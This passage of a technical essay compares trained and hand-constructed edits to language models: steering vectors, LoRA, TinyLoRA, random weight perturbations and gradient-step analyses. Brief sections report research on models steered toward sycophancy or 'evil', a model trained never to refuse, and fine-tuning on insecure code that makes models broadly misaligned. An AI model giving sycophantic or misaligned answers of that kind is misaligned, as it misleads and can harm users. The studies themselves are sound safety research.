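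Coordination across layers may add to the trained vectors' advantage, but most of the gap exists without it. The trained vectors in the first table each act at a single layer. The averaged vector scored 0.207 when added at every layer and 0.180 when added at only one, so using every layer hardly helps when the directions are poor.

More data probably doesn't explain the difference either, since both methods used the same examples in AxBench. A larger sample makes an average more precise, but that doesn't help if the average is (4, 1) and the direction that works is (0, 2).

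Gröger and colleagues rotated trained vectors to measure how exact their direction has to be. The median vector kept at least half its effect until it was rotated about 50 degrees toward a random direction. For four traits, such as answering in French, the limit was 44 degrees, and doubling the vector's length raised it to about 70. But when they rotated one trait's vector toward another's, half the effect was gone by 26 degrees. Training therefore doesn't have to find one exact direction. An averaged vector that fails at every strength probably points very far from the trained one, or has a large component that later layers use for something else.

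An averaged vector can even be a worse starting point for training than zero. In one experiment, Gröger and colleagues tried to make a partly trained version of OLMo 2 7B answer in each of 42 non-Latin scripts. They measured the average shift that two worked examples cause. Adding this shift alone produced none of the scripts. Training from the shift produced 24 to 33 of them, while training from zero produced 38 to 41.

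Trained vectors get more tuning, which may account for part of their lead. Wu, Yu and colleagues used 72 runs to choose the settings for each combination of loss and method on the two Gemma 2 models. Gradient descent on a vector doesn't choose its layer, so a trained vector can involve the same kind of selection step as a constructed one. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) describes training 32 BiPO vectors at nine candidate layers of one Llama model and seven of another, with checkpoints at 10, 15 and 20 epochs. Middle layers worked best.

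### One vector per layer and a reward

Mathematics looks like a hard case for a constant vector because each problem needs a different calculation. In *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025) trained one vector per layer by reinforcement learning and left the original weights unchanged. The model received a reward when its solution had the correct answer in a marked box. The table shows percent accuracy on GSM8K, a dataset of school math problems, after training on that dataset.

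| Model | Before | Vectors | LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.6 | 73.8 | 76.5 | 78.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B | 29.3 | 79.9 | 85.4 | 86.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.1 | 70.4 | 74.2 | 76.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 66.0 | 87.2 | 85.4 | 87.2 |

On MATH, a set of competition problems, models with the added vectors scored between 5.3 points below and 6.9 points above full fine-tuning. Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues conclude that the models already had the reasoning skills. The very low starting scores support this. If a few added vectors take a model from 1 percent to 70 percent, it was probably failing largely because it didn't present its answers as the grader required.

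In *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues, 2025), the same group studied what such vectors do by training a vector at one layer at a time. Most of these vectors improved performance on their own, but under ordinary random sampling none matched the full set, so coordination across layers does contribute here. In a 7-billion-parameter Qwen math model, the last layer's vector alone closed more than half of the gap between the original model and full training.

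No later layer processes that vector, so apart from the model's final rescaling, it changes a given token's score by the same amount at every position. The vector best matched the output matrix row for "To", and it changed probabilities most at the first word of the solution. Adding "To" to the end of the prompt, without the vector, improved accuracy by 10 to 11 points, about three quarters of the vector's gain.

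Reinforcement learning found an edit that could have been written by hand if anyone had known to try it. The vectors at earlier layers are less simple. After passing through the network, their effects were nearly orthogonal to the vectors trained at later layers. When the researchers trained new vectors at two middle layers and required them to be orthogonal to the original ones, the new vectors did worse.

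The reward can be crude. In *Label-Free Steering*, Vakada, Li and Ji (2026) had a model attempt each problem 32 to 64 times and rewarded the attempts that agreed with the most common answer, whether or not it was right. They trained only one bias vector in each of 28 layers, 100,352 parameters in total. This raised Qwen2.5 7B's accuracy on MATH-500 from 45.9 to 76.7 percent. A LoRA with the same number of parameters reached 69.3 percent, and full fine-tuning with the same reward reached 77.0 percent. Training used the test problems without their answers, but the vectors also raised accuracy on 4,500 other problems from 46.3 to 70.9 percent.

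When Vakada and colleagues based the reward on the true answers instead of the vote, the vectors stayed at 75.5 percent while full fine-tuning rose to 87.9 percent. The vectors had seemed sufficient only because the vote was too noisy a reward for full fine-tuning to do better.

They also found a possible way to choose a layer without training at each one. For a set of parameters S, let g be the gradient of the reward and P_S the projection onto the changes that S allows. For a small enough step size η, one step improves the reward by at least

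(η/2)|P_S g|²

One backward pass is enough to compute |P_S g|² for every layer. Ranking nine layers by this value, each with 3,584 trainable parameters, gave nearly the same order as ranking them by accuracy after training (rank correlation 0.917). The calculation could therefore replace a sweep over layers, but Vakada and colleagues tested it only for trained bias vectors.

### When the vector has to depend on the input

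A constant vector can still have a different effect on each input, because the later layers combine it with a different state. To find out how much variation a trained edit needs beyond that, Gröger and colleagues split the effect of a LoRA delta into two parts. If z is the input to a matrix and μ is its average over many texts, then

ΔW z = ΔW μ + ΔW(z − μ)

The term ΔW μ is the same vector for every input, while the other term varies. Across 17 tests of knowledge and reasoning in 18 models, keeping only the constant vector preserved 85 percent of LoRA's gain, and keeping only the varying term preserved 61 percent, so their effects overlap. Constant vectors trained from scratch, one per layer, reached an average accuracy of 74.6 percent, compared with 74.5 for LoRA and 62.0 before training.

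If a constant vector suffices this often, dependence on the input can't be the usual reason why averaged vectors fail. It does become important on some tasks:

- *Counting vowels.* The model had to give the number of vowels in a list of invented words modulo 3. Constant vectors scored 36 and 37 percent in two models, close to the 33 percent expected from guessing, while rank-64 LoRA scored 52 and 55 percent.
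- *Nested list operations.* In the experiments by Adila and colleagues, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 77.1 percent on the ListOps benchmark after full fine-tuning and 65.3 percent with one fixed vector per layer. A rank-one adapter, whose vector varies with the input but only along one direction, did no better. A rank-8 adapter reached 74.0 percent.
- *Early checkpoints.* After OLMo 2 had read 9 billion tokens, LoRA could make it write 40 to 42 of the 42 non-Latin scripts, and constant vectors only 7 or 8. By 105 billion tokens the two methods were nearly equal.

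Gröger and colleagues can partly predict such failures. They trained a linear classifier to recover the correct answer from the unedited model's activations, for six rules in four models. Constant vectors never learned a rule that the classifier couldn't recover. Both the vectors and the classifier scored near chance on vowels and perfectly on a rule about the first letter. The weak classifiers in the reference-frame experiment fit this pattern.

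Gröger and colleagues take these results to mean that a constant vector only activates what the model already has. The lookup table is hard to reconcile with that view, because its answers were arbitrary and the model can't have learned them beforehand, yet the trained vectors scored 0.86. Their explanation is that the vectors supply the table, which the model already has the ability to use. But then trained vectors can store new information, which a difference between two averages evidently did not capture.

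### Subtracting one fine-tune from another

Fierro and Roger kept the idea of a contrast but moved it from activations to weights. In contrastive weight steering, one copy of a model learns a behavior and another copy learns its opposite. With Δ₊ and Δ₋ for the two trained deltas and W₀ for the original weights, the edited model is

W' = W₀ + k(Δ₊ − Δ₋)

where k sets the strength and a negative k steers away from the behavior. As in an activation contrast, the subtraction removes what the two sides share. Suppose that both copies also learned to write shorter answers, which changed one weight by 3 in each copy, while a second weight changed by 2 in one and by −1 in the other. The deltas are (3, 2) and (3, −1), and their difference is (0, 3).

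Fierro and Roger gave the model simple questions with a system prompt that asked for a trait or its opposite. They then removed the system prompt and trained a LoRA on each set of answers. Their edit is the difference between the two LoRA deltas. If each delta has rank r, the difference can have a rank of up to 2r, so its form is much less restricted than that of a steering vector. They compared this edit with steering by an averaged activation contrast.

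Activation steering was surprisingly weak on sycophancy tests that differed more from the training questions than earlier evaluations had. Weight steering did better, especially at changing the content of an answer as well as its tone. The result was similar after the model had learned to trust users too much. It had been trained on greatest common divisor problems in which the user's suggested answer was always right, then tested on problems in which it was always wrong.

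They also steered a model toward being evil, then gave it multiple-choice questions about whether to act ethically. Weight steering carried over better than activation steering when the model answered directly. When the model reasoned first, the results depended heavily on the exact format of the question, and activation steering more often produced a final answer that contradicted the reasoning.

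Fierro and Roger also tested a model that had learned never to refuse a school math problem. They had only blatantly harmful questions to build a correction from, and they tested it on harmful questions written in the style of math problems. Weight steering restored refusals, but activation steering built from the same data did not. Mixing the refusal examples into the math training also generalized surprisingly far, so the subtraction isn't always necessary.

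These comparisons change both how the edit is found and what form it takes, so they can't show how much each contributes. Fierro and Roger used only one kind of activation steering in their main comparison, and they measured side effects with narrow multiple-choice tests that could have missed a capability loss in longer answers. Averaged vectors also perform much worse than trained vectors of the same form, so part of weight steering's advantage probably comes from gradient descent and not from the extra rank.

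Contrastive weight steering depends on training, even though its final step is subtraction and addition. Gradient descent on the weights produces every number in Δ₊ and Δ₋, and Fierro and Roger chose the amount of training by validation loss. The formula then isolates a behavior from the results of these two training runs.

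## How much search does fine-tuning perform?

On Gemma 2, the best trained steering vectors scored three times as high as averaged vectors of exactly the same form. Gradient descent clearly found something that averaging missed, but the scores don't show how much searching it did. That depends on what we count, and it is easy to confuse four quantities:

- *Rank* is the number of u vᵀ terms needed to write a matrix's delta.
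- *Trained parameters* are the numbers that the optimizer can adjust.
- *Bits* measure how much information it takes to pick out a successful edit, given the parts of the method that stay fixed.
- *Computation* is the work of finding the edit, such as the gradient steps or the answers that the model generates along the way.

An edit can be small on one of these measures and large on another. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, improved a model's mathematics by training only 13 numbers. Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, used no training. They made 5,000 versions of a model by adding random noise to all of its weights, and kept the versions that scored best. The table compares these edits with a ROME edit of GPT-2 XL and the rank-one LoRA that learned the spatial tasks, assuming 16 bits for each trained number.

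| Edit | Rank of each matrix's delta | Trained numbers | Bits, at most | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME, one fact | 1 | 1,600 | 25,600 | Up to 20 gradient steps |
| Rank-one LoRA, spatial tasks | 1 | 676,416 | 10.8 million | Training on 7,168 worked solutions |
| 13 trained numbers | 2 | 13 | 208 | 90,000 generated solutions |
| Best of 5,000 random edits | Full | 0 | 12.3 | 1 million generated solutions |

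The random edit has the highest rank and the fewest bits, and finding it took a million generated solutions. The ROME edit took at most 20 steps but can hold over a hundred times as many bits as the edit with 13 numbers. The 90,000 solutions are also from only a single run. Morris and colleagues tried seven learning rates with three random seeds each, so the total for one edit size is about 1.9 million.

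### What a bit measures

Two people with the same numbered list of random edits can identify an edit by its position. If a fraction p of the edits succeeds, the first success is at position 1/p on average, so one person can tell the other where it is in about −log₂ p bits. Selecting a successful edit therefore takes about 1 bit if half of the edits work and 12.3 bits if one in 5,000 works. Similarly, keeping the best of N candidates adds at most log₂ N bits to an edit.

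This lets us compare the selection steps in constructed and trained edits on the same scale. Sun and colleagues chose the settings of their refusal edit from 125 combinations, a choice that supplies at most 7 bits. Skianis and Likas chose each trained rank-one edit from up to 180 candidates, which supplies at most 7.5 bits in addition to whatever gradient descent contributed. The count covers only the final choice from a fixed list. An editor like GPT-6 Astra, which reads the model's output and then writes a new kind of edit, can get much more information from each trial.

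The value of p depends on what counts as success and where the candidates come from. In *Self-WSP*, 24 of 352 random edits to the looping Qwen model measurably improved its school math, so finding such an edit takes about 3.9 bits of selection. None of them matched Astra's edit. A good formula, such as Astra's activation contrast, produces candidates that succeed more often, so selection has to supply fewer bits.

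Blind guessing would take around 2²⁰⁸ trials to find one particular setting of 208 bits, and each additional bit doubles the expected number. Gradient descent avoids this doubling because each step uses the slope of the loss with respect to every trained number, whereas a guess yields only a score. Training can therefore find an edit with many bits with little compute.

### Few dimensions and few parameters

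Research on how small a trained edit can be goes back to the idea of intrinsic dimension. Instead of training all D weights, one trains a short vector z with d entries and spreads it over the weights with a fixed random matrix P:

θ = θ₀ + Pz

Here θ₀ denotes the original weights. The intrinsic dimension of a task is the smallest d that gives nearly the performance of full training. *Not How Many, But Which* (Sehanobish and Lovering, 2026) summarizes a 2020 study in which Aghajanyan and colleagues applied this idea to language models and found that a few hundred dimensions were enough.

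A small example shows why a random subspace can work. Suppose a model has three weights, all zero, and solves a task whenever they add up to 6. The solutions form a plane, and almost every line through the origin crosses it. Moving the weights by z times the random direction (1, 2, −1) makes them add up to 2z, so the solution is z = 3, which gives the weights (3, 6, −3). The intrinsic dimension measures how many conditions the edit has to meet, so here it is 1, however many weights the model has. The optimizer still has to find z.

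Morris and colleagues took this much further with a method called TinyLoRA. It changes each matrix W by

W' = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + v₂P₂ + …)Vᵀ

U, Σ and V describe the two largest components of W, and each Pᵢ is a fixed random 2×2 matrix. Training adjusts only the numbers vᵢ. Many weight matrices share the same numbers, so 13 are enough for the whole model. At 16 bits each, they take up 208 bits, or 26 bytes.

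Reinforcement learning on GSM8K raised the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model from 76 to 91 percent by training 13 numbers, and to 95 percent by training 120. Supervised training on written solutions reached only 83 and 84 percent at the same two sizes. Morris and colleagues attribute the difference to what the edit has to store under each method. The supervised loss covers all the wording of a written solution, including many details that have nothing to do with getting the answer right. In reinforcement learning, the only useful information is whether each sampled answer was correct, which is at most one bit per answer.

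These 208 bits are an upper limit on the information in the edit, given its fixed frame. Fewer would probably be enough, since other settings of the 13 numbers would presumably work as well. But the frame itself depends on pretraining, because U, Σ and V come from the pretrained weights. Given the same problems, Llama models needed about ten times as many trained numbers as Qwen models to reach the same performance, and larger models generally needed fewer than smaller ones. Morris and colleagues suggest that the knowledge is already in the model and only its style has to change, for example to longer solutions.

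Part of the gain on GSM8K may be even more superficial. In the paper's other experiment, which used different prompts and harder training problems, the same Qwen model scored 88.2 percent on GSM8K before any training and 91.8 percent with 13 trained numbers. The gains on harder tests are more convincing. Average accuracy across six math benchmarks rose from 40.3 to 50.1 percent with 13 numbers and to 53.2 percent with 196, compared with 55.2 percent for full fine-tuning.

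The number of trained parameters also leaves out the computation used to choose them. Sehanobish and Lovering froze the matrix A of a LoRA adapter and trained only 10,000 entries of B, out of about 20 million adapter parameters. They chose the entries at random or by a score. The score is the absolute value of an entry's average gradient over a few examples, so entries that different examples push in the same direction tend to score higher.

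| Qwen2.5-1.5B, reinforcement learning | GSM8K | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 9.5 | 17.4 |
| 10,000 random entries | 9.8 | 18.8 |
| 10,000 entries with the highest scores | 64.2 | 43.6 |
| All LoRA parameters | 62.8 | 41.4 |

The two small edits have the same number of trained parameters, but one does nothing and the other matches full LoRA. Specifying which 10,000 entries to train would take roughly 12 bits per entry, nearly as many as storing their values. The choice adds many bits but takes hardly any computation, since the scoring rule finds the entries in under 10 seconds. In supervised training, random entries did almost as well as chosen ones on most tests.

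Randomly chosen entries of B fail here, while TinyLoRA succeeds with 13 numbers and random matrices Pᵢ. Sehanobish and Lovering point out that Morris and colleagues tested TinyLoRA on models already trained to follow instructions, whereas random placement failed on base models. Another difference is that each number in TinyLoRA changes many weights at once, along the main directions of W, while an entry of B affects a single output coordinate.

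### Guessing near the pretrained weights

Gan and Isola measured directly how often a random edit helps. If s(θ) is the model's score and ε is random noise of a chosen size, they define the solution density as

δ(m) = probability that s(θ + ε) ≥ s(θ) + m

This is the p from the bit calculation, with success defined as an improvement of at least m. In the Qwen2.5 family, δ rises with model size. On GSM8K, 64 percent of random edits to the 32-billion-parameter model kept its accuracy at or above the original level, compared with none of 500 for the 0.5-billion-parameter model. By that weak standard, finding a successful edit of the largest model takes only 0.6 bits of selection.

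To get larger improvements, they scored 5,000 random edits on 200 practice problems, kept the best 50, and let the 50 edited models vote on each answer. The table shows accuracy for Qwen2.5-1.5B. GRPO is a widely used form of reinforcement learning, and Gan and Isola gave it about as much computation as the random search. The figures for the best single edit come from Cendra, Ezzerg and colleagues (2026), in *Can Bayesian Optimization Efficiently Find a Strong Single Expert in Neural Thickets?*

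| Method | MATH-500 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 43.2 | 58.8 |
| Best single random edit | 48.5 | 67.9 |
| Unedited model, majority vote over many answers | 50.0 | 69.1 |
| GRPO | 54.1 | 72.1 |
| Majority vote of the best 50 random edits | 59.7 | 76.4 |

The best single random edit achieves about half of GRPO's gain on MATH-500 and two thirds of it on GSM8K. Most of the remaining success comes from the vote, which is not a weight edit and needs 50 answers to each test question. Choosing 50 edits out of 5,000 also provides up to about 400 bits of information, compared with 12 for choosing one.

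Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, got the same gains without changing the network's weights. They gave every token in the vocabulary a fixed random bonus or penalty, added it to the model's output scores, and applied the same selection and voting. On MATH-500, this raised a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model from 63.3 to 81.3 percent. The same number of random weight edits reached 74.7 percent, and sampling answers from the original model and voting reached 77.7 percent. Selection helped more on weaker models, where most sampled answers are wrong.

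Dufour and colleagues conclude that the gains come from variety, selection and voting, and don't require a neighborhood full of specialized models. Their results don't rule out such a neighborhood, but we can infer little from the full method's success about how many bits a single good edit needs.

Some of the selected bits are also useless on new problems. Cendra and colleagues scored 200 candidate edits for GSM8K on the problems used for selection and on new ones. Candidates that did better on the selection problems also did better on the new ones, up to roughly the best quarter. Within that quarter, accuracy on the selection problems climbed from about 80 to 88 percent, while test accuracy stayed near 68 percent. Picking a candidate from the best quarter takes 2 bits of selection, and picking the very best of 200 takes 7.6. The additional 5.6 bits fitted the edit more closely to the selection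 problems without improving test accuracy.

They also found that Bayesian optimization, which uses the scores so far to choose the next edit to try, needs fewer trials than random search. With 200 candidates, it matched or beat the best of 1,000 random edits in most comparisons. On MATH-500, though, its edit scored highest on the selection problems but slightly below the unedited model on the test. When few edits are real improvements, a more effective search mainly finds edits that score well on the selection problems by chance.

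Guessing works for only some behaviors. Gröger and colleagues ran a similar random search on 18 models and rescored 20 edits per setting. On GSM8K, an average of 20 percent of the rescored edits counted as real improvements. The search found no real improvements in any model for answering in French, talking like a pirate or acting as a grumpy critic. These three behaviors tolerated the smallest range of changes to a trained edit.

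The median vector trained by Gröger and colleagues tolerated a rotation of about 50 degrees. In 1,000 dimensions, a random vector falls within 50 degrees of a given direction with probability of about 2⁻³⁹⁰. If only one direction worked, finding it would take about 390 bits of search and random guessing would never succeed in practice, yet they trained their vectors in 200 gradient steps. Random edits improve GSM8K scores because many different directions help.

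### Behavioral change per unit of weight change

Another way to compare training with chance is to ask how much an edit changes the output for its size. Shiromani (2026), in *What a Weight Update Buys*, calls this ratio leverage. For a small delta Δ, the change in the model's next-token probabilities, measured as a KL divergence, is approximately

½ΔᵀFΔ

where F is the Fisher matrix, which records how sensitive the probabilities are to each combination of weights. Leverage is this quantity divided by its average for random deltas of the same size. Suppose a model has 1,000 weights and only one of them affects the output. A random delta puts on average a thousandth of its squared size on that weight, so a delta that changes only that weight has a leverage of 1,000.

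Shiromani measured leverage for the successive training stages of several public models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

| Stage | Size of the delta relative to the weights | Leverage |
|---|---|---|
| A stretch of pretraining | 0.37–0.38 | 0.8–0.95 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.15–0.16 | 5.4–5.7 |
| Reinforcement learning from the base model | 0.0006–0.0015 | 388–1,508 |
| DPO | About 0.0001–0.001 | 378–22,570 |

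Reinforcement learning and DPO therefore make tiny weight changes in directions that affect the output hundreds or thousands of times as much as random ones. The effect depends mainly on how the changes to individual weights combine. For a DPO delta of a 1-billion-parameter OLMo model, leverage was 1,452 against random noise and 1,012 against the same delta with random signs, so randomizing the signs removes most of the effect even when each change keeps its size and position.

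Leverage doesn't measure the amount of search. Pretraining has a leverage of about 1, even though it uses far more computation than the later stages. Leverage also doesn't measure whether an edit helps. A harmful edit can change the output as strongly as a helpful one, and some of Gan and Isola's random edits improved the model, although random edits have an average leverage of 1 by definition.

Leverage also depends on training details. When Shiromani repeated the OLMo model's DPO stage from the same starting point, the delta's size came within 1 percent of the original and its leverage within 4 percent. A plainer version of DPO from that starting point gave about five times lower leverage at the same distance. The difference came mostly from combining a loss that adjusts for answer length with a larger batch. Leverage usually falls during training. In the repeated run it began near 3,300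 and ended near 1,500, so the early steps changed the output most for their size.

### How far one gradient step goes

If the early steps do most of the work, a single gradient might already contain much of the final edit. Zhou, Solombrino and colleagues (2025), in *On Task Vectors and Gradients*, examined this for trained deltas, which researchers who combine models call task vectors. If g₀ is the gradient of the loss at the original weights and η is the learning rate, the delta after one pass over the data is

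Δ₁ = −ηg₀

This is exact only because they assume that the whole dataset forms one batch, so that one pass is one step. The second step uses a new gradient, g₁, which is approximately g₀ − ηHg₀, where H contains the second derivatives of the loss. The delta is then

Δ₂ ≈ −2ηg₀ + η²Hg₀

The first term just repeats the first step. The second is the correction for curvature, which an edit based on the original gradient lacks.

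In experiments on seven image datasets, the first pass through the training data contributed the largest share of the total gradient, and the gradients of the first five passes had cosine similarities above 0.8 with that of the first. Combining models trained for a single pass worked about as well as combining fully trained ones. *Model Merging* (2026) restates this result and adds that the deltas of individual layers have low rank. But the fully trained models were better at their own tasks, so the later training contributed something.

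A single gradient step can remove most of the loss while leaving some weights far from their targets. Suppose the loss is ½(a² + 10b²) and training starts at a = 1 and b = 1. One step with learning rate η = 0.1 moves the weights to a = 0.9 and b = 0. The loss falls by 93 percent, but a has moved only a tenth of the way to its target of 0 and needs another 21 steps to get below 0.1. If the behavior depends on a, the first step barely changes it.

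How well the first gradient predicts later ones also depends on the kind of training. Sehanobish and Lovering compared gradients from different training steps in three Qwen2.5 models. The average cosine similarity was between 0.61 and 0.85 in supervised training, but between −0.03 and 0.04 with GRPO, where successive steps pointed in almost unrelated directions and largely cancelled. A formula that uses one ordinary GRPO gradient would therefore contain mostly noise.

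A very large batch seems to reduce this problem. Gan and Isola ran GRPO for a single step, using a large number of sampled answers. This raised Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy on GSM8K from 79.8 percent to 83.5 percent, about the same as the 83.2 percent after the ordinary run of 200 steps. The single step used ten times the ordinary learning rate, and its result was the best from a grid of settings, so it probably overstates the method's accuracy a little. Still, the 200 steps of the ordinary run weren't needed to reach about 83 percent.

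Nadaf tested whether the first step predicts a change in behavior. The training data were insecure programs. For comparison, the same code appeared in a second dataset as teaching material for a security course. Nadaf measured how strongly the model preferred a misaligned answer over an aligned one on 75 groups of unrelated prompts. The prediction for each group was the inner product

(gradient of the preference) · (direction of the first training step)

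The prediction from the first step had a correlation of 0.77 to 0.80 with the actual change in preference at checkpoints from step 20 to step 375, so it accounted for about 60 percent of the variation between groups of prompts.

Most of that prediction depends little on the content of the training data. The two datasets gave almost the same pattern across prompts, with a correlation of 0.99, and the difference between them was about 7 percent of what they had in common. Relative to the size of the step, a first step on harmless chat raised the preference for misaligned answers slightly more than a first step on insecure code. The preference shifts more easily on some prompts than on others, whatever the training text. It also did not predict how the models behaved in free conversation, where those trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers in 1.8 to 5.2 percent of cases and those trained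 on the teaching version did so in 4.5 to 8.0 percent.

By the same measure, the final deltas of three published misaligned models pointed toward the misaligned answers five to seven times less than the first step on insecure code did. Those models learned from different data, so this isn't a clean comparison of early and late training. But it means a delta can make a model broadly misaligned even if it points toward the misaligned answers much less than a first step that hardly changes the model's behavior.

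### From a gap to a conclusion about search

When a trained edit beats a constructed one, the result shows only that one formula failed, not that training succeeded because it searched more. Yao's edit to the end marker worked only after a correction, and on translation, copying two embeddings worked far better than the scripted task vector. Anyone who had tested only the weaker formula in either case would have overestimated how much search the task required.

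Proving that no formula can work requires a statement about every edit of a certain kind. The frozen-span bound is such a statement, but it also limits trained edits, so it can't explain a gap between constructed and trained edits. Testing random edits gives weaker evidence. If 5,000 random edits all fail, successful edits are probably rare among random ones, but they may still be common among edits built from activations.

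Heavy computation during training is also poor evidence that a task needed it. Adding the word "To" to the prompt gave most of the gain from one vector that Sinii and colleagues trained, and Barry's linear program replaced most of Astra's trials. In both cases, someone found the shorter method only after studying the result of the original search, so that search helped to find it.

Successful constructions raise the opposite problem, because counting only the last calculation can leave out search that took place elsewhere. Such search produced ROME's optimized target vector, the better wording behind the robot's repair, and the algorithm that Claude already had for the multiplication modules. If it were left out, all of these edits would look nearly free of search.

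Pretraining is the largest overlooked factor in whether a search finds a useful edit. Gan and Isola isolated its effect using a small network that continues curves such as sine waves and straight lines. They made 1,000 random edits to the network's weights and checked whether any edited version continued a particular straight line correctly. Without pretraining, none did. After pretraining on many types of curve, several did. After pretraining on straight lines alone, the unedited network was already nearly perfect, so edits had little to improve. Only the starting weights differed between these tests, so the amount of search an edit needs depends on both the task and the pretrained model.

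A fairer test would give both methods the same pretrained model, examples and targets, and record performance after every trial or gradient step. If a trained edit does no better after 200 steps than after one, the other 199 steps were unnecessary. If it keeps improving and a formula given the same information still does worse, the later steps add something the formula lacks, though a better formula might be able to calculate it.
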